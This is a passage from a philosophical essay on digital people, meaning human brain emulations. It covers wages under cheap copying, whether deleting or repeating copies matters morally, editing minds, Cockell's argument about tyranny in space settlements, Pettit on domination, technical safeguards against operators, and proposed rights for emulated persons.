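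Rising productivity could delay the fall in wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that technological progress might keep wages up for a while for human workers competing with AI, but that progress is likely to slow and scarce land and energy are likely to limit wages in the long run. For digital workers, Hanson's conclusion follows fairly directly if copying is cheap and unrestricted.

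How bad this would be depends on what a poor lawyer's life is like. Suppose an hour of life is worth 10 units of welfare to a lawyer earning $50,000 and 1 unit to a lawyer earning $2,500. Going from 10,000 lawyers to 200,000 would then double total welfare, though each lawyer would be far worse off than the original 10,000 were. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the idea that enough lives barely worth living are better than a smaller number of very good ones the Repugnant Conclusion. But if the poor lawyer's hour is worth minus 1, total welfare would fall from 100,000 units an hour to minus 200,000.

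### Are such lives worth living?

Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that poor emulations need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness. They could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement, and because nearly everyone would be poor, poverty would not make them feel inferior. He also points out that most people in history have lived near subsistence.

The economist Bryan Caplan disagrees in a review for Econlib (2016). He says that a middle-class parent would take no comfort in hearing that a child's future poverty was historically normal. He also asks why employers would not threaten emulations with the pains that Hanson says emulations could avoid. Hanson argues in his book that advanced industries rarely use pain to motivate workers, so it probably does not work well. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if employers used pain, but Stalin's nuclear scientists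 could not quit, and fear motivated them strongly.

Caplan is right about this. An emulation could not quit if her employer owned the only computer she was allowed to run on. Hanson himself warns in his essay that criminals could torture millions of stolen copies into working for them, and that torturing an upload might leave no physical evidence. His argument that poor digital workers would live well depends on their being able to leave a bad employer.

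Hanson's point about selection is also weaker than it looks. Selection may well produce people who prefer a hard life to no life, but people can be miserable for years and still want to go on living. For his point to hold, selection would have to favour people who enjoy such lives. Caplan expects employers to choose humble workaholics with little personal life. Some might be very happy, but others would just be people who never complain.

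Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that survey answers contradict the romantic view that people with very little enjoy life just as much as richer people. This does not settle whether poverty would make digital people enjoy life less, because many poor people today lack food and medicine, which a digital person would not need.

Limiting copying could prevent these wages. If the number of lawyers were capped at 50,000, each would keep $8,000 a year after paying for hardware. Hanson objects that copying would continue secretly or in other countries. He would rather tax copies and compensate the people who lose out, though he admits that, counted per copy, this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. A ban would also raise the question of whether people have a right to copy themselves.

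Another way is for workers to share ownership of the hardware. If $1,500 of each lawyer's rent pays for electricity and replacing worn-out chips, the other $500 is the owner's profit. Lawyers who owned the machines together would keep that $500, which would double what they had to spend. But if they used it to support more copies, the gain would disappear.

A community could combine the two by requiring anyone who makes a copy to give it enough capital to live on. If investments return 5% a year, $40,000 would cover a copy's hardware for as long as it lived. Copies would then work because they wanted more than the minimum, and people would make fewer of them. Outsiders who ignored the rule could still undercut the copies' wages, but the copies could still pay for their own computers.

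### What happens to a temporary copy?

A villager copies herself, and the copy spends the day drafting contracts. In the evening, the operator could delete the copy, merge her memories into the original or let her retire.

Hanson expects people to disagree about whether deleting the copy is the same as killing her. Some would dread it as death, while others would think it no worse than forgetting a party because they had been too drunk. But the drunk guest wakes up the next morning, whereas the copy who spent the day drafting contracts never does, and the villager who wakes up did none of that work.

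Parfit would say that this difference matters less than it seems. He argued that psychological continuity, meaning overlapping memories, intentions and character, is what matters in survival. Someone about to split into two people should therefore regard splitting as about as good as ordinary survival. On his view, the woman who woke up that morning survives as the original whatever happens to the copy. By evening, the copy has only one day of memories that the original lacks, so almost everything about the copy continues in the original.

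Deletion would then be more serious the longer the copy had lived apart from the original. After a day it would be close to losing a memory, but after ten years the copy might have married and changed her religion, and deleting her would be killing somebody. There is no obvious point at which deletion becomes killing, so the operator should ask the copy what she wants before deleting her, whatever she agreed to earlier. Even that may not protect people for long. Hanson expects competition to favour those who do not mind deletion and will take jobs that others refuse.

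By this formula, deleting a happy copy need not reduce total welfare if the operator uses the hardware to run someone equally happy. Few people would accept such a replacement as an excuse for killing a biological person, and it is no better an excuse for killing a digital one.

Merging would avoid the problem, since the original would remember both days and nobody's experiences would vanish. However, engineers would have to combine two sets of memories in one working brain. Hanson expects this to become possible only after people understand much more about how brains are organised.

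Slow retirement is technically easier and looks extremely cheap. At a thousandth of normal speed, the hardware rent drops from $2,000 a year to $2. Ignoring storage costs, $40 invested at a 5% return would cover that rent forever. Each experienced hour still uses as much computing as before, but most of the payments come thousands of years later.

The retired copy would need 50,000 outside years to experience 50, and the computers might stop running before then. If the operator had a one in a thousand chance of failing each year, the copy could expect to experience only about one year of retirement. A worker offered such a retirement as payment should consider whether anyone will keep the computers running long enough.

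### Do two identical runs contain twice the welfare?

Copies who do different things soon become different people. But an operator could run the same villager twice, with the same starting state and the same inputs, so that the villager has the same thoughts in both runs. Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that this would produce two experiences, not one.

Bostrom's main reason for counting identical experiences separately is ethical. If they counted only once, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so there would be no objection on the grounds of suffering. Bostrom finds it implausible that torturing a person could become less wrong because an identical brain exists somewhere else. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere whatever we do. Counting identical experiences only once would then imply that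 none of us could ever cause any pain.

He also argues that counting identical experiences only once would undermine science. In a large enough universe, some observers correctly measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and a few get 3.1 by accident. We can trust our reading of 2.7 because correct readings are far more common. But if each kind of experience counted only once, correct readings would be no more common than false ones.

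Bostrom then asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer lengthwise and putting insulation between the halves. The halves work as one machine until the insulation goes in. After that, each would respond separately if given different inputs, so there are two. He argues that in some intermediate cases, such as when the parts are unreliable, there could be a fractional number of experiences, so *N* might not be a whole number.

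Kent's thought experiment concerns good lives instead of painful ones. Alice and many others are 21 and terminally ill, and technicians can scan their brains before they die. Each would then live an equally good life in a rich simulated environment that has no effect on the outside world. Should the technicians run Alice's life *N* times, or run *N* different people's lives once each? If each life has value *V*, the total is *NV* either way. Repeating Alice's life is cheaper because it takes only one scan, so it seems they should choose her.

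Kent finds this hard to accept. He considers two alternatives, "replication futility", the view that repeating Alice's life adds nothing, and "replication inferiority", the view that it adds less than a different life would. He does not claim a full answer, but he still has the intuition that creating a billion identical Alices would be worse than creating a billion different people. He points out that this is consistent with each run having its own experiences. Bostrom could therefore be right about the number of experiences without settling their value.

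Kent sees no good reason why it should matter whether the runs happen at the same time or one after another. His point therefore applies to a village that resets to the same spring every thirty years. If all its inputs were the same each time, the villagers would live the same thirty years again and again. If replication futility is true, every cycle after the first would be worthless.

Anyone who discounts exact copies must also discount near copies, and decide how different two people have to be for both to count fully. If a second identical Alice adds nothing, it is hard to believe that changing the shade of one pixel in what she sees would give her life its full value. Kent warns that applying such a measure of difference to humans alive today could become a coded way of dehumanising disliked groups.

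Replication futility has appalling implications for painful lives, even if it is tempting for happy ones. An operator who had tortured Alice once could run the same torture again and claim to have done no further harm. It seems better to count the welfare of every run in full, and to treat variety as a separate reason for preferring different people. Fairness is another reason, since Kent notes that it might be unjust to give Alice many lives and everyone else none. A good reason to care about more than total welfare is that someone who cared about nothing else would still fill the computers with copies of whichever happy person took the least computing power to run.

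### Editing pain and contentment

Editing could raise *w* without more hardware. Doubling the villagers' average welfare per hour would add as much to the total as doubling their number.

A programmer could spare the villagers pain without editing their minds, by not sending pain signals. But pain warns people about injuries, and biological people who are born unable to feel it often hurt themselves badly. In the valley, the programmer could prevent the injuries as well. Alternatively, the programmer might keep the warning and remove the suffering. Mogensen mentions that some patients on morphine apparently still feel pain but do not find it unpleasant, though philosophers disagree about how to interpret such cases.

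An operator could also raise everyone's usual mood. Hedonism implies that this would be an enormous benefit. Other theories of well-being give reasons for caution, because people want to grieve for those they love, and a villager who felt cheerful at her brother's funeral would have lost something. An edit that raised her mood on ordinary days but left her able to grieve would be much easier to defend, though also much harder to make, since engineers might not know which parts of her emulation to alter.

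Making a worker content with bad conditions is worse. Suppose an employer makes the lawyer work sixteen hours a day, then edits her so that she no longer minds. Hedonism implies that the edit makes her better off. So does a desire theory that counts only what she actually wants, but many desire theories count what she would want if she were well informed and nobody had tampered with her. An objective-list theory would still count her lack of friends and free time against her welfare. The edit would also stop her complaints, which are the best evidence of how badly her employer treats her.

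Competition would encourage such edits. If the lawyer no longer wanted her $500 a year, employers could make 50,000 more lawyers and lower everyone's wage to $2,000. Hanson mentions that people might try to change workers' values with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, rerunning the experiment from the same saved state until it worked. He does not advocate this, and suspects it would be unnecessary because humans already vary so much. An employer would do less harm by choosing a worker who already loved long hours than by editing one who hated them. Designing a new mind to love them raises another problem.

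A reasonable test of an edit is whether the person would agree to it beforehand, knowing what it would do and having a decent alternative. Many people with chronic pain would agree to have it removed, but very few people would agree to stop minding a cruel employer if they could leave instead.

### What do experts expect?

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad caution that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

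The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. For the questions about welfare, participants had to assume that the first such mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median estimate was that within five years of its creation, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Most participants doubted that super-beneficiaries, defined as minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare, would contribute much of the total within ten years.

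Participants disagreed on whether the total welfare of digital minds would be positive, neutral or negative, but leaned slightly towards positive. Optimists thought that designers might deliberately make digital minds happy, or that the minds might improve their own welfare by modifying themselves. Pessimists worried that designers would neglect welfare, that people would mistreat digital minds, and that the minds would suffer during training.

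These answers apply to machine-learning systems, not to emulations, which are people copied from human brains. An emulation would not go through that kind of training and would start with a human need for company and rest. Designers might find it easier to make a machine-learning system that enjoyed drafting contracts all day than to find a person who did.

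## Can people be free when someone else runs their world?

Most writing about the freedom of people who depend on an operator concerns outer space, and much of it is by Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh.

### Cockell's argument about air

Cockell first made his case in *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008) and has developed it since. It runs roughly as follows.

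1. Anyone who steps outside a settlement on the Moon or Mars without protection dies almost at once. This is a fact about the place, not a form of tyranny.
2. Inside, machines make the air. Whoever runs them can withhold it, and the threat alone may be enough to make people obey.
3. One careless or angry person could kill everybody, so the settlers have good reason to want strict safety rules and close supervision.
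4. A tyrant can use the same rules. If he closes a meeting hall because its seals are unsafe, few settlers will know enough to contradict him.
5. Much of what weakens tyrants on Earth is missing. Settlers cannot slip across a border, and news and goods reach them through very few channels.
6. Space therefore favours tyranny unless people plan against it.

People could also make the opposite mistake to the one in step 4. In *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth* (2015), a collection he edited, Cockell points out that settlers who don't understand the dangers may see a necessary rule as despotism, because people on Earth live without that rule.

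In 2008 Cockell thought space settlers would need so many laws to protect their freedom that the laws would probably become a kind of despotism. He has since become more hopeful. Summarising his book *Interplanetary Liberty*, Cockell (2022) writes that central power in space is unavoidable and even useful, but that tyranny is not inevitable. He recommends assuming that tyranny will emerge and building checks against it beforehand.

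Many of his checks are pieces of equipment. Settlers should have several ways of making oxygen and several suppliers, who together make more than the settlers need. Ideally each habitat would have its own oxygen machine. Ground Based Space Matters' *Freedom Engineering*, a report of a talk he gave in 2021, mentions MOXIE, a NASA device that made oxygen from the Martian atmosphere. MOXIE produced about 12 grams an hour at its best, and a person needs about 840 grams a day, so each settler would need three. The machine also needs a zirconium component, and anyone who controlled the supply of that component would control the air. MOXIE would be useless on the Moon, which has almost no atmosphere.

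Spacesuits matter because people can't leave a settlement if they can't go outside. In *Extraterrestrial Liberty* (2015), Cockell asks for suits that are reliable, plentiful and easy to put on, and for free access to all information about oxygen supply and demand. He told Space Settlement Progress, in *Freedom Engineering in Space*, that settlers might also choose members by lot to attend meetings about oxygen and publish reports, and might limit how long anyone can hold a safety job.

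Engineers already install spare equipment to prevent accidents, so much of this would cost little extra. But safety and freedom sometimes conflict. For instance, a tyrant could find dissidents using the same cameras and microphones that help engineers find cracks in a habitat. Cockell accepts that a determined tyrant with enough support could still succeed.

### Does space really favour tyranny?

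The aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin thinks competition between Martian cities would protect settlers' freedom, because the cities would need immigrants and the freest would attract the most. The blog Darwinian Conservatism (2024) quotes him as saying "a successful extraterrestrial tyranny is impossible because no one would move there".

This would discourage a city from being openly tyrannical, but a ruler could wait to become a tyrant until the immigrants had arrived. Cockell replies that a population isolated under one power is hard to free. A totalitarian government on Earth might also found its own settlement. The first settlers might then have no choice about living there, and their grandchildren would certainly have none.

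Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, argues that liberty depends more on institutions than on surroundings. He proposes that every settlement belong from the start to a federation that guarantees individual rights and is hard for local rulers to defy. His model is the United States, which added 37 states to the original 13 without any of them becoming totalitarian. He says distance would not prevent such a federation, because a message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars, while one from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 might have taken weeks.

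The federation would still have to act after the message arrived. A ruler can turn off the air in an afternoon, months before a ship could reach Mars. The American example is also less encouraging than Crawford suggests. He discusses slavery as a cause of the Civil War, but states held millions of people as slaves under the federal constitution for more than seventy years. A federation protects only the people it recognises as having rights, which should worry digital people in particular.

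Another objection is that people restrict freedom, not the vacuum of space. In Tom Godwin's 1954 story *The Cold Equations*, a girl stows away on a small spaceship carrying medicine. It has too little fuel for her extra weight, so she has to go out of the airlock. In Cockell's collection, the novelist Stephen Baxter reports the critic Paul Kincaid's complaint that human decisions killed her, not the laws of physics. Somebody designed a ship with almost no spare fuel and relied on a sign to keep people out. Baxter warns that confusing natural limits with human choices makes it easy for a ruler to say that everyone must obey him because there is a vacuum outside.

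Cockell could agree with nearly all of this, since his case for spare oxygen machines assumes that design makes a difference. These objections don't refute the more modest claim that space gives rulers unusual means of control and unusually good excuses for using them. Marginal Revolution's *Would a multi-planet humanity be freer?* (2018) supports that claim, suggesting that people in a company settlement might have about as much liberty as people on an oil platform or a cruise ship.

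However, a tyrant in a habitat breathes the same air as everyone else, and if he suffocates the mechanics, he will soon have nobody to repair the pumps. The farmers and mechanics can strike, which gives them bargaining power.

### From air to computing power

Digital villagers need computing power much as people in a habitat need air, and whoever keeps supplying it can demand obedience in return. Cockell's remedies carry over fairly well. The villagers could deal with several firms, insist on spare capacity and publish who runs which machines. They could also own computers, as people in a habitat could own home oxygen machines.

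Digital people would be safer than biological people in one respect. Losing computing power would only pause a digital person, as long as somebody keeps her saved state, while a person without air dies within minutes.

In most other respects their position is much worse. Suppose a woman plans to speak at the meeting of households and propose changing the operator. A man who controlled her air could only threaten or kill her, and her neighbours would probably notice. The operator of the valley could copy her the night before, let the copy believe it was talking to a friend and ask who else supported the plan. If the copy said nothing, he could reset it and try again with a different friend. He could also let the meeting happen, then reset the whole valley to that morning so that nobody remembered the speech. If he understood how her brain worked, he could read the plan directly or remove the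 anger behind it.

Spare capacity doesn't prevent any of these abuses or even make leaving safe. When a settler buys oxygen from a new supplier, the old one loses his power over her. But when a digital villager moves to a rival's computers, the old operator may keep her saved state and restart it whenever he likes. From her point of view, she then has an even chance of waking up in the old place. The villagers also can't strike unless they do paid work for the operator, since he doesn't live in the valley and may have no use for its wheat.

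### Why a kind operator is not enough

Now suppose the operator is kind. He never reads, alters or copies anyone, he answers requests politely, and he charges a fair price. Are the villagers free?

On one traditional view, freedom is the absence of interference. A person is free to do something if nobody prevents her, so the villagers are as free as anyone on Earth, and freer than people with an intrusive government.

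The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a different view in *Republicanism* (1997). He holds that freedom is the absence of domination, and that a person is dominated when someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The slave can do as he pleases, but only because the master allows it, so he has reason to keep the master in a good mood. The villagers are in the same position and would probably learn to please the operator.

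On Pettit's view, people can also remain free when someone interferes with them. If the meeting votes to ration computing power during a shortage and the operator carries out the vote, he slows everybody down but doesn't dominate them, because they control what he does.

Philosophers such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the older view can explain what is wrong with the kindly master. A master with unchecked power might use it, and that probability already reduces the slave's freedom. Carter and Kramer see no reason to call the slave unfree if the master were certain never to interfere.

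This disagreement matters less for the valley than it seems to, because nobody can be sure for long that an operator will be good. He may die, go bankrupt or sell the business. If there were a 1% chance each year that a cruel person took over, the chance of avoiding one for a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. On both views, therefore, nobody should have unchecked power over a village that is meant to last. The views differ only if the operator's goodness could be guaranteed, as with a perfectly reliable machine. Pettit's view implies that the villagers would be unfree even then, which some people will find perceptive and others too strict.

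Thomas Simpson raised a more awkward objection in 2017, arguing that Pettit's ideal is impossible to achieve. Any check on a powerful person consists of other people, and enough of them acting together could overpower anyone. Pettit can answer that a crowd that might act together is not yet an agent with a will of its own. But a small committee that holds the passwords to the valley could easily agree to act together. It seems better to treat domination as a matter of degree, and to ask how many people would have to misuse their power and how many others would find out.

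### What could hold an operator back?

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) quotes Anders Sandberg's suggestions for protecting emulated people, which include strict privacy, legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant machines. Nobody has applied these methods to a digital person, but engineers use versions of all of them for ordinary data. The overheads in the table are rough estimates for today's general-purpose techniques.

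| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What the operator could still do | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several operators run the valley side by side | Secretly changing it, or switching it off | Read and copy everyone | Three or four times the hardware |
| Independent inspectors | Long-running abuse | Act between visits | Mainly salaries |
| Computing on encrypted data | Reading minds | Copy, pause, reset or delete | Often thousands of times the computing, or more |
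| Sealed chips that report what they run | Reading or altering through software | Attack the hardware, or switch it off | Often less than 10% extra |
| Mathematical proof of each step | Faking the results | Read everyone, or run a secret copy | Often 100,000 times the computing, or more |

None of these can work from inside the valley alone. If a villager asked for proof that the operator was running her world honestly, she would see whatever he chose to show her, and he might be able to edit her until she found it convincing. Someone outside has to check, preferably someone who cares about her and whom the operator can't influence.

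If several operators each run the valley, they can compare results. A classic theorem in computer science shows that ordinary machines exchanging unsigned messages can agree despite *f* dishonest ones only if there are at least 3*f* + 1 machines in total, so it takes four operators to guard against one dishonest operator and seven to guard against two. But if Bostrom is right that identical runs contain separate experiences, four operators are running four separate villages. When one village differs from the others, correcting it means overwriting a thousand people who have just lived through something different.

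Operators can avoid this by running one valley and dividing control over it. Engineers can split a password into *n* parts so that any *k* of them will open the system. If seven people each hold a part and *k* is five, five of them would have to conspire to alter the valley, but any three could block an urgent repair. Raising *k* makes abuse harder but emergencies more dangerous.

Because the villagers run at 260 times normal speed, an inspector who visited monthly would leave them alone with the operator for about 21 of their own years between visits. Interviewing them might not help, because the operator could have reset anyone who had a complaint. The inspectors would need continuous records, stored where the operator couldn't change them. Records detailed enough to reveal tampering with a mind might also let the inspectors read it, so the villagers would have to worry about the inspectors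 as well as the operator.

Encryption could protect them from both. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on scrambled data and produce a scrambled answer without unscrambling it. The operator could run the villagers' brains without being able to read their thoughts. At 10,000 times the usual computing, though, hardware that could otherwise run them at normal speed would give them about 53 minutes of experience per outside year. Special chips may reduce the extra computing time a good deal. But faster hardware would not stop the operator from copying the scrambled data or restoring yesterday's version. With the usual schemes, he could even change a value he couldn't read, such as the strength of a pain signal, if he knew where it was stored.

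Sealed chips are far cheaper. They keep data encrypted in memory and sign a statement identifying the program they have loaded, so that someone elsewhere can check that it is the agreed one. That person has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has tampered with the machine. In 2025, several university teams broke the protection on current Intel and AMD server chips by attaching homemade devices, costing between about $50 and $1,000, to the memory. The attacks require physical access to the computer. An operator has that access, and the manufacturers do not claim to protect against it.

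With a mathematical proof, the operator can show that a program ran correctly without anybody having to trust the hardware. The proof is a short certificate that anybody can check in a fraction of a second. But if producing it takes 100,000 times as much computing as running the program, proving one second of life in the valley would occupy the valley's own computers for more than a day.

Checkers could save work by sampling. The operator would publish a digital fingerprint of the valley's state every second, and the checkers would later choose 300 seconds at random and demand proofs for those. If he had tampered with 1% of all the seconds, they would catch him about 95% of the time. But if he had altered one villager's mind during a single second of a year, they would almost certainly miss it.

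Even a perfect proof that the operator ran the valley correctly could not show that he wasn't also secretly running a copy of it. Nor can anyone prove that they have deleted ordinary data, since they might have copied it first. Preventing secret copies therefore means either stopping the operator from ever holding a usable one, which is the purpose of sealed chips, or finding the hidden computers. Chomanski mentions monitoring energy use to find them. This might reveal a whole stolen village, but probably not a single stolen person running slowly.

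The most promising arrangement would combine several of these safeguards. Operators in different countries could hold parts of the password, use sealed chips from more than one maker and send fingerprints to outsiders. An abuser would then have to defeat every safeguard without anyone involved revealing it, which would greatly reduce domination but not end it.

### Good people or good institutions?

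Chomanski asks whether it could be right to create emulated people at all, given how vulnerable they would be. He uses Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, which says that one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from the other person, and that person has the discretion to withhold it. She becomes less vulnerable if she has more suppliers, if she needs the thing less, or if rules limit the supplier's discretion. Cockell's oxygen machines reduce vulnerability mostly by adding suppliers.

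Adults often accept some vulnerability, for example when they board a plane. Chomanski thinks emulated people are more like small children, who didn't choose their dependence, except that they would have adult minds and might stay dependent all their lives. To find out what makes such dependence wrong, he imagines a genie making an offer to a man called Balthasar. The genie will let a frozen embryo that would otherwise never develop grow into a child with good prospects, but will also put a device in the child's head that lets Balthasar change the child's personality or kill the child by pressing a button.

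In one version of the story, everybody in Balthasar's world can be relied on to act justly, and Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept. In another, people are selfish and enjoy cruelty, and accepting would clearly be wrong. The device and the child are the same in both versions, but people's expected behavior differs. In the real world, that behavior depends largely on the rules and incentives around them, so Chomanski concludes that protecting emulated people is more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics.

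Pettit's followers could accept this conclusion but not everything in the first version. In their view, anyone who controls a kill switch in a child's head dominates that child, however good the controller is. They might still allow Balthasar to accept, since the alternative is no life, but they would want him to destroy the controls if he ever could.

Chomanski also criticises the obvious institutions. Interest groups might capture a system of licences for creators. He cites studies that found child-protection investigations made no difference to children's well-being, and others that found little good evidence about whether research ethics boards protect anyone. The standard answer in Pettit's tradition is to let citizens challenge official decisions, but Chomanski doubts that voters would bother to learn how emulated people were faring. This objection is stronger if emulated people have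 no vote.

His own proposal is to protect digital people through competition. Those who earned wages could pay protection agencies, and each agency would watch for mistreatment by its rivals because it could win over their unhappy clients. Governments could likewise compete for digital citizens and the taxes they pay.

The proposal is attractive because it does not depend on anyone's kindness. But Chomanski presents it only as a sketch, and he has no evidence that such agencies would do better than the institutions he criticises. An agency cannot help a client who is reset before she can call it, and a client who changes agency may still leave a copy with the old operator. If copying drives wages down to the cost of renting a computer, the people in most danger will also be the least able to pay. A villager who planned to upload could sign with an agency while she still had a body, which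 Chomanski notes would make things easier, but her daughter could not.

If the valley's horses were emulated, they could not hire anybody. Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of mistreated animals and keep some of the damages. He admits that this would give the outsiders a financial reason to find abuse, or even to hope for it, and that places might compete for business by defining abuse more narrowly. He doesn't know how to prevent this competition.

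### Two ways to lose a world without a tyrant

Removing the operator's power would not protect the inhabitants' freedom if they gave it up themselves. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains ideas from which one could construct two such dystopias, at opposite extremes.

One ends in the experience machine. Nobody forces the villagers into it. Some of them start spending their evenings in private versions of the valley, where the neighbours are software, always pleased to see them and never bringing up old debts. Real company begins to seem like hard work, so people visit less, which makes the shared valley duller for those who remain. Eventually everyone lives alone in a pleasant world, and the village has ended without anyone choosing that, even though the villagers chose every step themselves.

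In the other dystopia, people are far too involved in one another's lives. Nozick calls it demoktesis, or "ownership of the people, by the people, for the people". It begins when some people sell shares in particular rights over themselves, such as the right to decide what work they do, what they wear, whom they marry and which books they read. They sell for various private reasons, and every sale is voluntary. In time nearly everybody has sold most of the shares in themselves and bought a few in others.

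In Nozick's satirical story, the shareholders then have to meet constantly to vote on one another's lives. To save time, they hold a convention and trade shares until each person owns exactly one share in everyone, including themselves. They then make general rules for everyone. When the meetings grow too large, only those who represent at least 100,000 votes may attend. Young people can refuse to join, but then they have to leave, and no settlement on Mars has lasted more than six months. The resulting system is recognisably a modern democratic state.

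This is not a very convincing argument against democracy. Actual democracies did not come about by people selling themselves, and many have constitutions that stop majorities from deciding whom people marry or what they read. It is more serious as a warning to the valley, because a person's appearance, home, company and running speed there are all computer settings, and rights over settings are easy to sell. People already sign away a lot of control over their data without reading the terms.

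Suppose the villagers need money for their hardware and sell one another shares in these settings. If 1,001 of them end up owning one another equally, each villager has only one of the 1,001 votes on whether she may marry. Even if each of the other thousand is equally likely to vote for or against, her own vote decides the outcome only about one time in forty. She no longer needs to fear an operator, but she still needs her neighbours' permission for everything the settings control.

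Voting might not give them much control over large questions either. Between 2009 and 2012 Facebook let its users vote on some of its rules, but a result was binding only if 30% of users took part. The last vote needed about 300 million voters to be binding, and fewer than 700,000 took part. The company then abolished the system.

Joint ownership of the computers is still one of the better protections against an operator, but it becomes dangerous when it extends to the people running on them. Nozick thought a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery, so he could not object to any step in his own story. Anyone who objects to how it ends has to accept that some control over oneself should not be for sale. If a villager could never sell the right to decide who copies her, she would have one fewer thing to bargain with, but nobody could acquire a majority share in her.

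## Which rights would digital people need?

A digital person would need several rights that nobody has had to claim before, including the right to decide who copies her. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* contains an early list of such rights, first presented in 2010. Under it, nobody could shut down a fully conscious emulation, experiment on it or alter its source code against its will. The emulation would also have the right to read that code, copy itself or refuse to, hide its thoughts and determine its own life.

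A list like this leaves open who pays for the rights and what happens when they conflict. Holden Karnofsky's sketch on Cold Takes is more useful for those questions because it describes what a company would owe each digital person it runs.

### Karnofsky's contract

Karnofsky imagines the first years of digital people under sensible regulation. A company owns the computers, but the law treats the people running on them as full persons, not as property. The company must give each of them:

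- prepaid running until at least 100 years after the birth of the biological original
- full information about being a digital person, including how to contact important people
- a starting environment with plenty of virtual food and water, where nobody inflicts violence or suffering on them
- a bank account with some money in it, which they can add to by working
- a promise not to make significant changes to their environment without their consent
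- a promise to stop running them if they ask.

At first, only adults may have themselves copied. Digital people can later copy themselves or have children if they buy long contracts for the newcomers. Copies owe their creators nothing. Karnofsky contrasts this with a world where whoever owns a server can run whatever they want on it. People there might experiment on copies, force them to work, or publish them for anyone to abuse.

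He offers the sketch only to make such a world easier to picture, but it is detailed enough to test.

### When the prepaid years run out

The right to keep running protects a digital person from dying because her operator has lost interest in her. Under Karnofsky's contract, a villager who uploads at 40 gets 60 prepaid years, while her mother, who uploads at 95, gets five. After that, the operator may stop running them, even if they offer to pay for more time.

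The time limit saves the daughter little money. If hardware costs $2,000 a year and the fund earns 5%, paying for sixty years in advance costs about $37,900, while a permanent fund costs $40,000. The mother's five years cost only about $8,700, so a permanent fund would cost her much more. A law could reasonably require permanent funds for younger people and ask the community to help pay for older people.

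Money will not keep the daughter running if the operator closes down or refuses to continue. She would then survive only if somebody kept her saved state, which the contract does not require. The operator should at least have to transfer that state to another operator or a public archive before he stops running her.

The contract also sets its term in calendar years. An operator who ran the daughter at a thousandth of normal speed for sixty years would keep his promise but give her only 22 days of life. At 260 times normal speed, she would get 15,600 years. But Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a tentative list of claims about living alongside digital minds, point out that wars, revolutions and seizures of property might speed up too. If one came every fifty experienced years, her contract would have to survive 312 of them. Bostrom and Shulman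 conclude that people would need extremely stable peace and economic protection.

### When should the running stop?

Unlike a biological person, a digital person in unbearable misery might never die. Karnofsky therefore requires the operator to stop running anyone who asks. This seems too hasty, since people sometimes want to die on a terrible evening and are later glad that somebody stopped them. A waiting period would help, but it should be measured in the person's own time, because someone running at 260 times normal speed would experience a calendar month as more than twenty years.

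The operator could also agree to stop running a digital woman on Monday, then restart her from a state saved on Sunday. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests considering a right to leave some conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies who objected to being reloaded. Sunday's version had not yet objected, so the ban would also have to cover states saved before the objection. That is harder to justify for a state saved ten years before her troubles began, because that younger version might be very glad to live. The simplest solution is to ask her, when she decides to stop, which of her saved states anyone may ever use.

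In a talk reported by Gizmodo, Anders Sandberg warned that an emulation might have rights but also have a life not worth experiencing, or be unable to express its wishes. He asked when we should shut down such an emulation, and whether we would instead store it indefinitely. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2003 that making the first conscious machines would be like deliberately engineering infants with mental disabilities for research. He said these machines would suffer from their defects and have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee.

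Storage looks better than deletion for a damaged person who cannot say what she wants. She feels nothing while stored, and engineers may later learn how to repair her. But storage makes it easy to postpone the decision forever, so somebody should be required to review her case at fixed intervals. It would be better still not to start a scan that engineers expect to be badly damaged.

### Being told, and being asked

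Most other rights depend on the right to be told one's situation. A digital villager, for example, cannot renew a contract she has never heard of. She needs to know that she is software, who runs her, when her prepaid time ends, and whether anyone is running other copies of her.

A digital person's right to refuse changes to her mind protects her from edits that would remove her objections. Bostrom and Shulman warn that even informed consent may not protect minds as capable as a human adult's, because someone may have engineered the consent, or one unusually compliant person may copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass. For the same reason, they would avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created.

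One suggested safeguard is to let a saved earlier version of a person judge a later change. Suppose a woman wants an edit that would make her slower to anger. The operator saves a copy of her, makes the edit and runs the edited version for a month. The operator then wakes the saved copy, shows her what happened during the month and asks whether she approves. This could catch an edit that removed her wish to reverse it.

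But if the earlier woman says no, there are two women, and the edited one has lived for a month and may want to go on living. Deleting her to enforce the veto would wrong her, and keeping both would add a person to the village after every vetoed edit. A trial of a few hours would make the problem less serious but miss slow effects.

Changes to shared surroundings need a different rule. Karnofsky would let people request changes only if everyone else affected agreed. If each of 1,000 villagers independently had a 99% chance of agreeing to a new bridge, the chance of unanimous agreement would be about 1 in 23,000. It would make more sense to give each villager a veto over changes to her own mind, body and home, but only a vote on the bridge.

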